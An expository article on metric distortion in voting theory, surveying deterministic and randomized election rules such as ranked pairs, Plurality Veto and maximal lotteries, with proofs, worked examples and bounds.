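Kempe used a general technique for bounding distortion to prove that both chain-based rules do much worse than 5. With the ballots, a winner w and a possible optimum o fixed, finding the worst metric is a **linear program**, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the distances, which must form a metric consistent with the ballots. The program sets the cost of o to 1 and maximises the cost of w.

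A computer can solve this program for every pair of candidates and then elect the candidate with the lowest worst case. No deterministic rule has lower distortion. But the procedure doesn't show how large that worst case can get across all elections.

Every linear program has a **dual**, which here is a minimisation problem. Any valid solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives an upper limit on the original maximum. One valid solution is therefore enough to prove a bound, without considering all possible metrics.

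Kempe reads these solutions as flows through a grid with a row for each voter and a column for each candidate. One unit starts in every row in w's column, and everything must end up in o's column. The flow can move in two ways:

- Along a voter's row, from a candidate to one whom that voter ranks lower. This is free.
- From one voter to another within the column of any candidate other than o. This charges both voters 1 per unit moved.

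Each unit that arrives in o's column also adds 1 to the charge on that row's voter. The largest total charge on any voter is then an upper bound on SC(w)/SC(o).

The four-step proof above is such a flow. Moves along a row replace a voter's distance to one candidate with the distance to a less-liked candidate, and moves between rows use the inequality for the trip through o. The total for a voter in B but not in A is 5, made up of 1 for passing on a unit in w's column, 2 for receiving two units in x's column, and 2 when those units arrive at o. No other voter's total exceeds 3.

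Longer chains work the same way. If a chain of k majority wins leads from w to o, the cost of w is at most 2k + 1 times the cost of o. Each additional link adds 2 to this factor, whereas applying the support bound to each link separately would multiply it by 3.

This gives an upper bound for ranked pairs and Schulze, because both rules guarantee a chain of head-to-head wins from w to o, each at least as large as o's win over w.

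- **At least a fraction 1/√(2m) of the voters prefer w to o.** The support bound then gives at most 2√(2m) − 1.
- **Fewer voters than that prefer w to o.** Every link in the chain is then so lopsided that less than a fraction 1/√(2m) of the voters disagree with it. Over √(m/2) consecutive links, the dissenters add up to less than half of the voters, so the candidate at the start of such a stretch beats the one at the end. The chain shrinks to about √(2m) majority wins, and the bound is again about 2√(2m).

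Kempe tried to improve this bound and failed, then found the matching bad elections by looking at the ballots that allowed no low-cost flow. In a version with 50 candidates, two voters rank them in a fixed order. Each of the other ten voters cuts that list into blocks and ranks the blocks from last to first, keeping the original order inside each block. Only one voter cuts the list between any two consecutive candidates, so each candidate beats the next by 11 to 1, but the last beats the first by 10 to 2.

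Ranked pairs and Schulze both elect the first candidate. Under Kempe's distances, the first candidate has a cost of 118 and the last has a cost of 20, a ratio of 5.9. With 200 candidates and 22 voters, the ratio is about 11. The distortion of both rules therefore grows in proportion to √m. Both rules can follow a long chain of near-unanimous comparisons and elect a candidate whom nearly everyone likes less than the one at the other end.

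### Trading one majority against another

Munagala and Wang refuted the conjecture that margins cannot help. They started from the uncovered set, which guarantees a factor of 3 if w beats o directly and 5 if w beats o only through an intermediate candidate. Since only the larger factor matters, a rule can accept a weaker direct result in return for a stronger indirect one.

Let t be a threshold between 1/2 and 1. A candidate w belongs to the **weighted uncovered set** if, for every rival y, one of these conditions holds:

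- at least a fraction 1 − t of the voters prefer w to y;
- at least 1 − t prefer w to some x, and at least t prefer x to y.

With t = 1/2 this is the ordinary uncovered set. To show that some candidate always qualifies, Charikar and colleagues suggest a variant of Copeland's rule. A candidate suffers a heavy defeat when more than a fraction t of the voters prefer the opponent, and the rule picks a candidate w with the fewest heavy defeats. If some y kept w out of the set, then y would defeat w heavily, and so would everyone who defeats y heavily. But then w would have more heavy defeats than y, which contradicts the choice of w.

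The direct condition guarantees a factor of 2/(1 − t) − 1, by the support bound. For the indirect condition, the same flow as before works with groups of different sizes. It passes through a fraction 1 − t of the voters on the way from w to x and through a fraction t on the way from x to o. A voter who belongs only to the second group pays 1 + 2/t, and one in the first group pays at most 2/(1 − t) − 1. So the guarantee is the larger of these two numbers:

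| Threshold t | 2/(1 − t) − 1 | 1 + 2/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 0.618 | 4.236 | 4.236 |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 3.86 |

The two bounds are equal when t² = 1 − t, which gives t = (√5 − 1)/2, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Both bounds are then 2 + √5, or about 4.236. Munagala and Wang also gave elections on a line in which every other threshold does worse, so this method cannot guarantee a lower factor. It also doesn't help the worst-off voters, because the factor on the measure that Goel and colleagues used for them is still at least 5 at every threshold.

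### Are margins enough?

Head-to-head results are easier to collect than rankings. Charikar and colleagues point out that asking randomly chosen voters about pairs of candidates is enough to estimate the whole table. A deterministic rule that uses full rankings can reach distortion 3, and so can a lottery that uses only the margins. But Charikar and colleagues proved that any deterministic rule that uses only the margins has distortion at least 3.112.

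The proof relies on the fact that many different sets of ballots produce the same head-to-head table. It uses five candidates, numbered 0 to 4, in a cycle where each winning share is larger than the last. Candidate 4 beats 0 with 60.7% of the vote, 0 beats 1 with 64.1%, 1 beats 2 with 67.7%, 2 beats 3 with 71.6%, and 3 beats 4 with 75.6%. A symmetric cycle would not work, because every candidate would then be within a factor of 3 of the best.

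Suppose the rule elects candidate 2. The adversary makes candidate 1 optimal and chooses ballots on which the 35.9% of voters who prefer 1 to 0 all rank 1 first. These voters are located at candidate 1, 2 units from every other candidate. The remaining 64.1% are 1 unit from candidate 1, 1 unit from anyone they prefer to 1, and 3 units from anyone they rank below 1. The average distance to candidate 1 is therefore 0.641. The 67.7% of voters who prefer 1 to 2 are each 2 units farther from 2 than from 1, and the rest are equally far from both, so the average distance to candidate 2 is 0.641 + 2 × 0.677 = 1.995. The ratio of the two averages is about 3.11.

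A rule with access to the ballots could count how many voters rank candidate 1 first, but the table doesn't contain that number. Similar arrangements work against 1, 3 and 4. Candidate 0 loses to 4 by too little for this metric, so Charikar and colleagues needed a different one, in which two of the candidates are only half as far from the optimum.

They also lowered the upper bound from 4.236 to 3.932, by comparing the winner w with a **proxy** k that stands in for o. (The proxy may be o itself.) Their condition guarantees that w costs at most 1 + 2g times as much as o, for a chosen number g. If k is not o, the share of voters who prefer o to w must be at most g times the share who prefer k to o. In addition, every way of dividing the candidates into two sides, with o and k on one side and w on the other, must pass a test:

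- Find the candidate on o's side with the least support against w.
- Find the candidate on w's side with the most support against either o or k.
- The former's share must be at most g times the latter's.

The number of possible divisions doubles with each extra candidate. Charikar and colleagues handled these divisions using patterns that involve at most one candidate besides w, o and k.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, found a way to use any number of candidates. For a given w and k, there is an arrow from a to b whenever the share of voters who prefer b to w is at most g times the share who prefer a to k. If a path of arrows leads from w to k, then under any division it begins on w's side and ends on k's side, so at least one of its arrows crosses over, and that arrow is enough to pass the test. Each division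 needs only one arrow, though different divisions may use different ones, so the factor g enters the bound once, however long the path. In contrast, every additional link in one of Kempe's chains adds 2.

A smaller g gives a better bound but makes suitable paths rarer. Lin and Wang proved that with g = √2, some candidate always has the paths it needs against every rival. Electing such a candidate gives distortion at most 1 + 2√2, or about 3.828. If no such candidate existed, the missing paths would imply contradictory inequalities. In one case, two candidates in the same race would each have a share below 1/g², or one half, although their shares must add up to 1.

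An example with two candidates shows that this is also the exact distortion of their rule. When the vote splits 58.6% to 41.4%, both candidates can qualify, and a fixed tie-break may then elect the one with fewer votes. Majority rule would elect the other candidate, so the example gives a lower bound for this rule but not for weighted tournament rules in general.

Lin and Wang also raised the lower bound to 3.183, with a construction of 17 candidates and 1,810 weighted rankings. They found it by computer search and checked it in exact arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-based tools played a primary part in designing the search and writing the verification code. The best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee from margins alone is therefore between 3.183 and 3.828. With up to four candidates, ranked pairs achieves 3, and with five, the best guarantee is between 3.112 and 3.335.

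## How can a deterministic rule reach the best possible bound of 3?

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached distortion 3 in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* with a rule that compares the winner to the voters' first choices. A table of head-to-head results does not record those first choices.

### Pairing the voters

Suppose we can give every voter v a partner u, so that each voter is the partner of exactly one voter and v likes the winner w at least as much as u's first choice. (Voters may be their own partners.) We call this a **matching** for w. Any candidate who has a matching costs at most 3 times as much as the optimal candidate o. For a single voter v and partner u, the argument goes as follows:

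1. Since v likes w at least as much as u's first choice, d(v, w) ≤ d(v, u's first choice).
2. Going from v to u's first choice by way of o and then u is no shorter than going directly. So d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + d(u, o) + d(u, u's first choice).
3. No candidate is closer to u than u's first choice, so the last term is at most d(u, o). This leaves d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o).

Now add this up over all voters v. Each voter's distance to o appears once when that voter is v, and twice when that voter is somebody's partner:

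SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + 2·SC(o) = 3·SC(o).

The matching doesn't depend on o, so a rule can find it without knowing which candidate is optimal.

The same pairing also limits the total distance for the voters who are worst off. The k voters farthest from w have k different partners, so adding up the inequality for those k voters alone shows that their total distance to w is at most 3 times the total distance to o for the k voters farthest from o. Copeland's rule guarantees only a factor of 5 on this measure. The bound improves if voters are very close to their favourites. For example, when the members of a club elect one of themselves and all rank themselves first, the last term in step 2 is zero, and the factor falls from 3 to 2.

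Munagala and Wang had already found a condition that guarantees a factor of 3, and Kempe found it independently, but they could not prove that some candidate always meets it. The condition requires a matching against each possible o, and the matchings may differ. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that some candidate always meets a stronger condition, which requires a single matching that works against every o.

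### Why some candidate always has a matching

A matching for w may not exist, because some voters may have too few possible partners. For example, if 60 voters rank w last and only 40 rank w first, there is no matching, because each of the 60 needs a different partner who ranks w first. So a candidate with more last places than first places never has a matching.

More generally, a group's possible partners are the voters whose first choice is either w or someone whom at least one member of the group ranks below w. The group **blocks** w if it has more members than possible partners. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about pairing, w has a matching if and only if no group blocks w.

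According to the **ranking-matching lemma**, every election has a candidate whom no group blocks. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved it by contradiction. Suppose the lemma is false, and take an election with the fewest voters in which every candidate is blocked by some group. For each candidate, choose a blocking group that would no longer block the candidate if any member left. Let *a* be a candidate with the largest chosen group, *X*, with ties broken by a suitable rule. Let *D* contain *a* and every candidate whom at least one member of *X* ranks below *a*. Every member of *X* then prefers all candidates outside *D* to *a*.

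Now set aside the voters in X and the candidates in D. What remains is a smaller election, so in it some candidate b has a matching. Consider the group that supposedly blocks b in the full election:

- **Its members inside X.** They are only part of X, because of how we chose a, and no smaller part of X blocks a. So there are enough first places among a and the candidates they rank below a. They rank b above a, so b has at least as many.
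- **Its members outside X.** They have enough possible partners among the supporters of candidates outside D, because b has a matching in the smaller election.

The two sets of partners don't overlap, so the group cannot block b. The remaining candidates may have more first places than there are remaining voters, so Gkatzelis and colleagues proved the lemma for any nonnegative weights on voters and candidates, as long as the two totals are equal.

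**Plurality Matching** goes through the candidates and elects one who has a matching. A computer can do this quickly, but it would be hard to explain to voters why the winner won.

### Plurality Veto

In *Plurality Veto* (2022), Kizilkaya and Kempe replaced the search with a procedure simple enough to run by hand. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Each voter in turn then removes one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. There are as many voters as points, so every point is removed, and the candidate who loses the last one wins.

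Here is an election with five voters, in which a starts with 2 points, b with 1 and c with 2:

| Voter | Ballot | Removes a point from | Points left for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | c, b, a | a | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | c, b, a | a | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | b, a, c | b | 0, 0, 0 |

Candidate b wins, although a and c tie for the most first-place votes. Instant-runoff voting would eliminate b in the first round, even though b beats each of the others by three votes to two.

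The vetoes always give the winner w a matching. When voter v removes a point that voter u gave, u becomes v's partner. Each voter removes one point and each point is removed once, so each voter has exactly one partner and is the partner of exactly one voter. Since w still has a point at every veto, v likes w at least as much as the candidate x who loses the point, and x is u's first choice. In the table, voters 1 and 3 are each other's partners, as are voters 2 and 4, and voter 5 is their own partner.

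So the procedure also proves, without the induction, that a candidate with a matching exists. But it does not always find a good candidate. Suppose each of the two pairs is replaced by 100 voters, and voter 5 still votes last. Candidate c and the 100 voters who rank c first are at one point, a, b and voter 5 are at another point 2 units away, and the other 100 voters are midway between the two points. Then b wins with a total distance of 300 from the voters, while c's total is 102, a ratio of 2.94. Changing the order of vetoes cannot elect c, because c has 101 last places and only 100 first places.

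Plurality Veto needs only two answers from each voter, a first choice and a veto, but the voters have to wait for one another. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, shorten the wait by holding small elections in parallel. Voters with the same favourite form a group. Groups combine into larger ones and use Plurality Veto to choose among their winners, until one winner remains. The analysis relies on steps 1 and 2 above, which hold even if o is no longer in the running. Added up over the voters, they give

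SC(w) ≤ 2·SC(o) + (total distance from the voters to their favourite remaining candidates).

Before any groups combine, everyone's favourite remains, and the last term is at most SC(o). Each level of combining adds at most 2·SC(o), so a protocol with r rounds of answers has distortion at most 2r − 1. If the voters have 100 different favourites, three rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 5, and nobody has to rank more than ten candidates at a time.

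### Compromise candidates

Under the original rule, a candidate whom no voter ranks first starts with no points and cannot win, even if every voter likes that candidate.

In one example, ten voters have ten different favourites and all rank b second. Each voter is 1 unit from their favourite, 1 unit from b and 3 units from everyone else. The total distance is 10 to b and 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 to any of the favourites. Plurality Veto elects only first choices, so its winner's total distance is 2.8 times b's, whatever the order of the vetoes. The ratio approaches 3 as more such voters are added, each with a different favourite, and the same holds for any other rule that elects only first choices.

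### Everyone vetoes at once

The winner can also depend on the order of the vetoes. If voter 5 goes first in the table's election, c has no points left when voter 2's turn comes. Voter 2 then has to remove b's only point, and a wins. In *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) regard this as a fatal flaw for practical use, because a rule should treat all voters alike.

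In their simultaneous version, every voter continuously takes points from their least-liked remaining candidate, at a rate of one point per unit of time, for one unit of time. A candidate with no points drops out only when some voter tries to veto them. All candidates still in the race at the end win jointly.

In the five-voter election, voters 1, 2 and 5 start by reducing c's points, which run out at time 2/3. By then voters 3 and 4 have reduced a's points from 2 to 2/3. Voter 5 then joins them in reducing a's points, while voters 1 and 2 reduce b's. At time 8/9, a runs out and b still has 5/9 of a point, so b is the only winner.

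A candidate with no first places can now win, because candidates don't drop out just for having no points. If one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, all three candidates tie, including b, whom neither voter ranks first. Such a candidate can never win alone, because whoever loses the last points also stays in.

All the joint winners share a matching, so each is within a factor of 3 of the optimum. Kizilkaya and Kempe proved that the rule also has several properties people expect of a fair election. Moving a winner up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose. If more than half of the voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, the winners come from that set. A candidate whom most voters rank last cannot win.

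But the rule lacks some other well-known properties. It can reject a Condorcet winner, as Gkatzelis and colleagues showed with seven voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, d, a |

Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by four votes to three. But one voter ranks a last and nobody ranks a first, so that voter has no possible partner and a has no matching. The support bound puts every Condorcet winner within a factor of 3, so a rule can fix this by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using vetoes otherwise.

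The repair weakens the guarantee when voters are close to their favourites. If every voter is located exactly at their first choice, a candidate with a matching is within a factor of 2 of the optimum. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that, in the same case, a rule that always elects Condorcet winners can be worse than the optimum by a factor of at least 3 − 12/(m + 2) with m candidates, which is 2.88 when m is 100.

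The simultaneous version can also choose a joint winner whom every voter ranks below the same rival. For example, if two voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a, all four tie, although both voters prefer b to c. This can happen only when neither the candidate nor the rival has any first-place votes. Removing such candidates from the list of winners would be simple and would never leave the list empty. Another flaw is that a candidate can be among the winners in both halves of an electorate but lose when the halves vote together.

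### Majorities and minorities

In 1981, before work on metric distortion began, Hervé Moulin defined the **proportional veto core** as the set of candidates whom no group of voters can block. Every candidate has the same weight, however many voters rank them first. With three candidates, any group of more than a third of the voters can block the candidate whom they all rank last.

Kizilkaya and Kempe showed that candidates with a matching form a core of the same sort, with first-place votes as the weights. This core consists of exactly the candidates who can win if voters veto one after another in some order, provided that candidates without points stay in until somebody vetoes them. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) extends the connection to the division of goods by showing that Plurality Veto and Moulin's veto procedure are versions of serial dictatorship, in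 which people take turns picking an item.

The choice of weights determines which voters the rule protects. Suppose 60 voters rank the candidates a, b, c and 40 rank them c, b, a. Plurality Veto elects a, the last choice of the other 40 voters. Under Moulin's core, the 40 voters can block a and the 60 can block c, so only b can win.

In *k-Approval Veto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study rules between these two. A candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them among their top k, and each voter has k vetoes. With k = 1 this is Plurality Veto with ties, and with k = m it elects from Moulin's core. They measure minority protection by the largest number ℓ such that, whenever more than a fraction s/ℓ of the voters rank the same s candidates below all others, none of those s candidates wins. The protection is at least k, so with k = 4, a candidate whom more than a quarter of the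 voters rank last cannot win.

The drawback is a distortion of 2k + 1 for k below m, and 2m − 1 for k = m. With ten candidates, the distortion is 3 for k = 1, 9 for k = 4 and 19 for k = 10, which is as bad as plurality. The value for k = m follows directly from the support bound. If fewer than n/m voters preferred w to o, the remaining voters would be numerous enough to block w. So at least n/m voters prefer w to o, and the cost of w is at most 2m − 1 times the optimum.

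An election with k + 1 voters and k + 1 candidates, in which each voter ranks a different candidate last, attains 2k + 1. Each candidate starts with k points and loses them all to the voter who ranks it last, so all the candidates tie. Suppose the voter who ranks o last is midway between o and the other candidates, which are 2 units from o, and the remaining k voters are at o. Then o has cost 1, and every other candidate has cost 2k + 1. For k = 1, this is the election with two voters who disagree.

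In the election with 60 and 40 voters, the support bound implies that the total distance from the voters to a is at most 2.33 times the optimum. But the total distance to b could be 4 times the total distance to a, if the 60 voters are at a and the 40 are midway between a and the shared location of b and c. Protecting the minority from its last choice thus weakens the guarantee on total distance. Kizilkaya and Kempe left open whether another rule could give the same protection while weakening the guarantee less.

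A larger k is no better on measures that pay more attention to individual voters. For the median voter's distance, Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 5, the same as Copeland's rule, while no larger k gives any finite bound. In the arrangement just described, the median voter is 0 units from a and 2 units from b, so electing b is infinitely worse by that measure.

Judging a winner by the distance of the farthest voter doesn't distinguish the rules either. If even one voter prefers w to o, that voter's distance from o is at least half the distance between w and o. It follows that no voter is more than 3 times as far from w as the farthest voter is from o. This bound is the best possible, and almost any sensible winner meets it, including the winner under k-Approval Veto for every k. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggest that expressing the protection of minorities in terms of distances may require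 a subtler measure or an entirely new idea.

### Good guarantees for distances and utilities

Plurality Veto does badly if the ballots reflect general utilities instead of distances. In the earlier election with 201 voters, b wins with only one first-place vote. If all voters give their whole unit of utility to their first choice, b has a total utility of 1 and a has 100. With more voters, the ratio grows without limit, even with only three candidates. Plurality has the best possible order of utilitarian distortion, m², but its metric distortion is 2m − 1.

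*Pruned Plurality Veto*, a rule from *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), does reasonably well on both metric and utilitarian distortion. It ignores candidates with few first-place votes and runs Plurality Veto on the rest. For any small positive ε, it can achieve metric distortion 9 + ε and utilitarian distortion of order m²/ε.

If the rule ignores every candidate with fewer than εn/m first-place votes, for some ε below 1, then the winner has at least εn/m. The proof of plurality's utilitarian bound of m² requires only that the winner have at least n/m first-place votes, so the same argument gives this rule a bound of m²/ε.

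For distances, the risk is that the rule ignores o. The ignored candidates together have fewer than εn first places, so more than (1 − ε)n voters still have their favourite among the remaining candidates. At least one of these voters is within SC(o)/((1 − ε)n) of o, and that voter's favourite, x, is at most twice as far from o as the voter is. By the triangle inequality, SC(x) is at most 1 + 2/(1 − ε) times SC(o), which is close to 3 when ε is small. Plurality Veto picks a candidate whose SC is at most 3 times SC(x), and therefore at most about 9 times SC(o).

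The inequality that Chen and colleagues use for their tree gives a much better figure. Voters who keep their favourite are at least as close to it as to o. The others, fewer than εn of them, can go to x by way of o. The total distance from the voters to their favourite remaining candidates is therefore at most SC(o) plus εn times the distance from o to x, and the winner's cost is at most

3 + 2ε/(1 − ε)

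times the cost of o. With ε = 1/3, the metric distortion is at most 4 and the utilitarian distortion at most 3m². With ε = 1/10, the bounds are about 3.22 and 10m². For ten candidates, the utilitarian guarantee is thus 300 or 1,000, compared with 100 for plurality, whose metric distortion is 19.

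## How much can a lottery improve on 3?

In the election with two voters who disagree, any deterministic rule can have a distortion of 3, while a coin toss has a distortion of at most 2. Until 2023, nobody had found a lottery that beats 3 by a fixed margin in every election. The best lottery published since then has a distortion of 2.1248, and no lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, point out that a lottery's probabilities can also be used as shares of a budget or turns in power, as with Rome's two consuls, who swapped roles every month. If the lottery is used to draw a single winner, the guarantee covers the average over the possible winners, and the one drawn may be far worse than that average.

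### A random voter's favourite

**Random Dictatorship** picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Anshelevich and Postl proved that its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, where n is the number of voters.

Suppose the draw picks voter u. As in the proof for matchings, the triangle inequality gives, for any other voter v,

d(v, u's favourite) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o).

The drawn voter u is at distance at most d(u, o) from the winner. In the sum of all voters' bounds over the n possible draws, each voter's distance to o appears n − 1 times when somebody else is drawn. When that voter is drawn, it appears 2(n − 1) times in the other voters' bounds and once in the voter's own. The total is 3n − 2 times. Each draw has probability 1/n, so the expected cost is at most (3 − 2/n) · SC(o).

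Two different kinds of election reach this bound. In the first, 99 voters are at o and one voter, midway between o and w, votes for w. Candidate w wins with probability 1/100 but has 199 times the cost of o, so the expected cost is 0.99 + 1.99 = 2.98 times the optimum. The second is the earlier election in which ten voters have ten different favourites and all rank the same compromise candidate second. Each favourite has 2.8 times the cost of the compromise, and 2.8 = 3 − 2/10.

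Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah adjusted the probabilities to get a distortion of 3 − 2/m with m candidates. This improves on 3 when there are few candidates, but the advantage shrinks toward zero as m grows.

### Why no lottery can guarantee 2

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, recalls a conjecture that some lottery achieves 2. An election with three candidates and twenty voters is enough to refute it:

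| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, c, b |
| 9 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

The adversary can make any of the three optimal. The voters who rank that candidate first are then at the same point as the candidate, 2 units from the other two. Everyone else is 1 unit from the optimal candidate, 1 unit from anyone they prefer to it, and 3 units from anyone they rank below it. The social costs are:

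| Optimal candidate | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 31 | 29 |
| b | 31 | 11 | 29 |
| c | 40 | 40 | 18 |

A fair coin between a and b has a ratio of 21/11, or 1.91, in the first two rows, but 40/18, or 2.22, in the third. To improve on 2.22, the lottery must give c some probability p. The ratio in the third row is then (40 − 22p)/18, and the average of the ratios in the first two rows is (21 + 8p)/11. As p rises, the first expression falls and the second grows, until both equal 2.026 at p = 0.16. So every lottery has a ratio of 2.026 or more in at least one of the three rows.

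Larger elections give stronger bounds, as two pairs of researchers found independently. Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy reached 2.0631 with seven candidates. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan found elections whose bound approaches 2.11264 as the number of candidates grows, and nobody has raised that figure since.

### Biased metrics

Three metrics were enough to rule out a distortion of 2, but a guarantee has to hold in every metric consistent with the voters' rankings. Charikar and Ramakrishnan showed that checking a small family, the **biased metrics**, is enough. These metrics have only one parameter per candidate.

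Choose a candidate o to be optimal, and give each candidate c a number x(c) ≥ 0, with x(o) = 0. For each voter v, the biased metric sets

d(v, o) = ½ · max [x(a) − x(b)], over all a and b where v ranks a above b or a = b,

d(v, c) = d(v, o) + min x(b), over c itself and every b that v ranks below c.

To see why this family contains a worst case, start with any consistent metric and let x(c) be the distance from o to c. There are two limits on where a voter can be:

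- If v ranks a above b, then x(a) ≤ d(v, o) + d(v, a) ≤ d(v, o) + d(v, b) ≤ 2·d(v, o) + x(b). So d(v, o) is at least half of x(a) − x(b).
- If v ranks c above b, then d(v, c) ≤ d(v, b) ≤ d(v, o) + x(b). So c can be farther away than o by at most x(b).

The biased metric makes the total distance from the voters to o as small as the ballots allow, and the extra distance to every other candidate as large as they allow. Replacing the original metric with a biased one therefore cannot lower the ratio. Charikar and Ramakrishnan also checked that the new distances obey the triangle inequality. The three metrics in the table above are biased metrics, with x = 2 for every candidate except the optimal one.

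The family also leads to a test that doesn't involve distances. Take any set I of candidates that includes o, and call the candidates outside it outsiders. Let q be the share of voters who rank at least one outsider above o. Draw a winner from the lottery and, separately, a random voter. Let L be the chance that the winner is an outsider whom this voter ranks below every member of I. If L ≤ λq for every choice of o and I, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

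The test works because we can compute costs by integrating over a distance threshold t. For each t, let I be the set of candidates with x at most t. A voter's extra distance to the winner is more than t exactly when the winner is outside I and the voter ranks it below every candidate in I. Also, 2·d(v, o) is more than t whenever voter v ranks a candidate outside I above o. Integrating L over all t therefore gives the expected extra cost, and integrating q gives at most 2·SC(o).

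### Maximal lotteries

Alice and Bob play a game in which each names a candidate, possibly by lottery, and a random voter decides which of the two wins. If they name the same candidate, they toss a coin. A **maximal lottery** is an equilibrium strategy of this game, so it wins with probability at least 1/2 whatever the other player does. Charikar and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks that candidate with certainty.

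In the cycle that was worst for Copeland's rule, w beats x and x beats o, both by 501 votes to 500, while o beats w by 1,000 to 1. The maximal lottery takes these margins into account, electing x with probability 999/1001 and each of the others with probability 1/1001. It therefore almost never elects w, whose cost is nearly five times that of o. But x's cost is 1,502 and o's is 502, so the lottery's expected cost is still 2.99 times that of o.

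Charikar and colleagues proved that the lottery's distortion never exceeds 3. Let P be the chance that the lottery elects an outsider, and suppose P is neither 0 nor 1, since those cases are easier.

1. Suppose Alice draws only from the lottery's candidates in I, while Bob uses the full lottery. Alice cannot win more than half of the time. When Bob also draws from I, she wins exactly half, so when he draws an outsider she wins at most half. Any voter who ranks all of I above Bob's outsider is sure to side with Alice. So L is at most P/2.
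2. If the lottery draws an outsider, a random voter prefers it to o with probability at most q. If it draws a member of I, a voter who prefers that candidate to o must either prefer it to a randomly drawn outsider or prefer the outsider to o. The first has probability at most ½ and the second at most q.
3. The full lottery beats o at least half of the time, so ½ ≤ Pq + (1 − P)(½ + q). This simplifies to P/2 ≤ q.

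Together these give L ≤ q, which is the test with λ = 1.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala had already shown that no lottery using only head-to-head results can guarantee less than 3. Suppose there are 100 candidates and every two-way race is a tie. Some candidate has at most a 1% chance of winning, and the voters can be placed so that this candidate is optimal. Half of them rank it first and are at its location, 2 units from every other candidate. The other half rank it last and are 1 unit from every candidate. Each of the other 99 candidates then has 3 times the optimal candidate's total distance from the voters, so the expected ratio is at least 2.98, and this bound approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows. If the rule uses only the winner of each race and not the margin, no lottery can guarantee less than 4.

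### Mixing two lotteries

Maximal lotteries do well in both of the elections that are bad for Random Dictatorship. They elect o when 99 of the 100 voters are at o, and they elect the compromise when everyone has a different favourite. Tossing a coin between the two rules is still not enough to beat 3, because the same election can be bad for both.

Suppose 49 of 100 voters are located at candidate o and rank o first, w second and everyone else after that. Each of the other 51 voters ranks a different personal favourite first, then w, then o, then the other 50 favourites. Those 51 voters are 1 unit from o, w and their own favourite, and 3 units from the other favourites. The 49 voters are 2 units from every candidate except o. The total cost is 51 for o, 149 for w and 249 for each favourite. Candidate w is the Condorcet winner, beating o by 51 votes to 49, so the maximal lottery elects w,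 whose cost is 2.92 times that of o. Random Dictatorship elects one of the 51 favourites 51% of the time and o otherwise, so its expected cost is 2.98 times that of o.

But the favourites are easy to identify, since each loses to both o and w by 99 votes to 1. If the rule discards them and then lets a random voter choose between o and w, the expected cost is 101, or 1.98 times the optimum.

Charikar and colleagues built this into a rule called RaDiUS, which elects a random voter's favourite member of the weighted uncovered set, which Munagala and Wang had used for deterministic rules. On its own, RaDiUS does no better than 3. But a maximal lottery comes close to a factor of 3 only when nearly half the voters are tightly clustered around o. Any candidate who beats o by a wide margin must then also be close to o, because at least one voter in the cluster prefers them to o. RaDiUS does much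 better than usual in such elections.

The combined rule uses a maximal lottery about 55% of the time. Otherwise it uses RaDiUS, with the threshold for a wide margin drawn at random between 50% and 88%. Charikar and colleagues chose the distribution of thresholds so that the terms in the bound that depend on the metric cancel. This gave a distortion of 2.753, the first below 3.

In August 2026, Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Qilin Ye independently lowered the bound to 5/2 by finding a simpler rule to combine with the maximal lottery, which Frank calls Integrated Veto. This rule works like simultaneous Plurality Veto, except that candidates drop out as soon as they have no points, and each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their average number of points over the whole process. In the earlier five-voter election, where b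 was the only winner of the simultaneous veto, the chances under Integrated Veto are 39% for a, 35% for b and 27% for c.

To prove that this works, let R be the share of all points that outsiders hold. As long as some outsider j has points, every voter who ranks all of I above j must be taking points from an outsider, so R falls at a rate no less than the share of such voters. The outsiders' total chance of winning grows at the rate 2R. L therefore grows by at most 2R times the drop in R, and over the whole process it reaches at most the square of R's starting value. That starting value is the outsiders' share of first places, which is at most q, so L is at most q².

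For a maximal lottery, L is at most q and also at most ½. In terms of the distortion that the test allows, the two rules compare as follows:

| q | Maximal lottery | Integrated Veto | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

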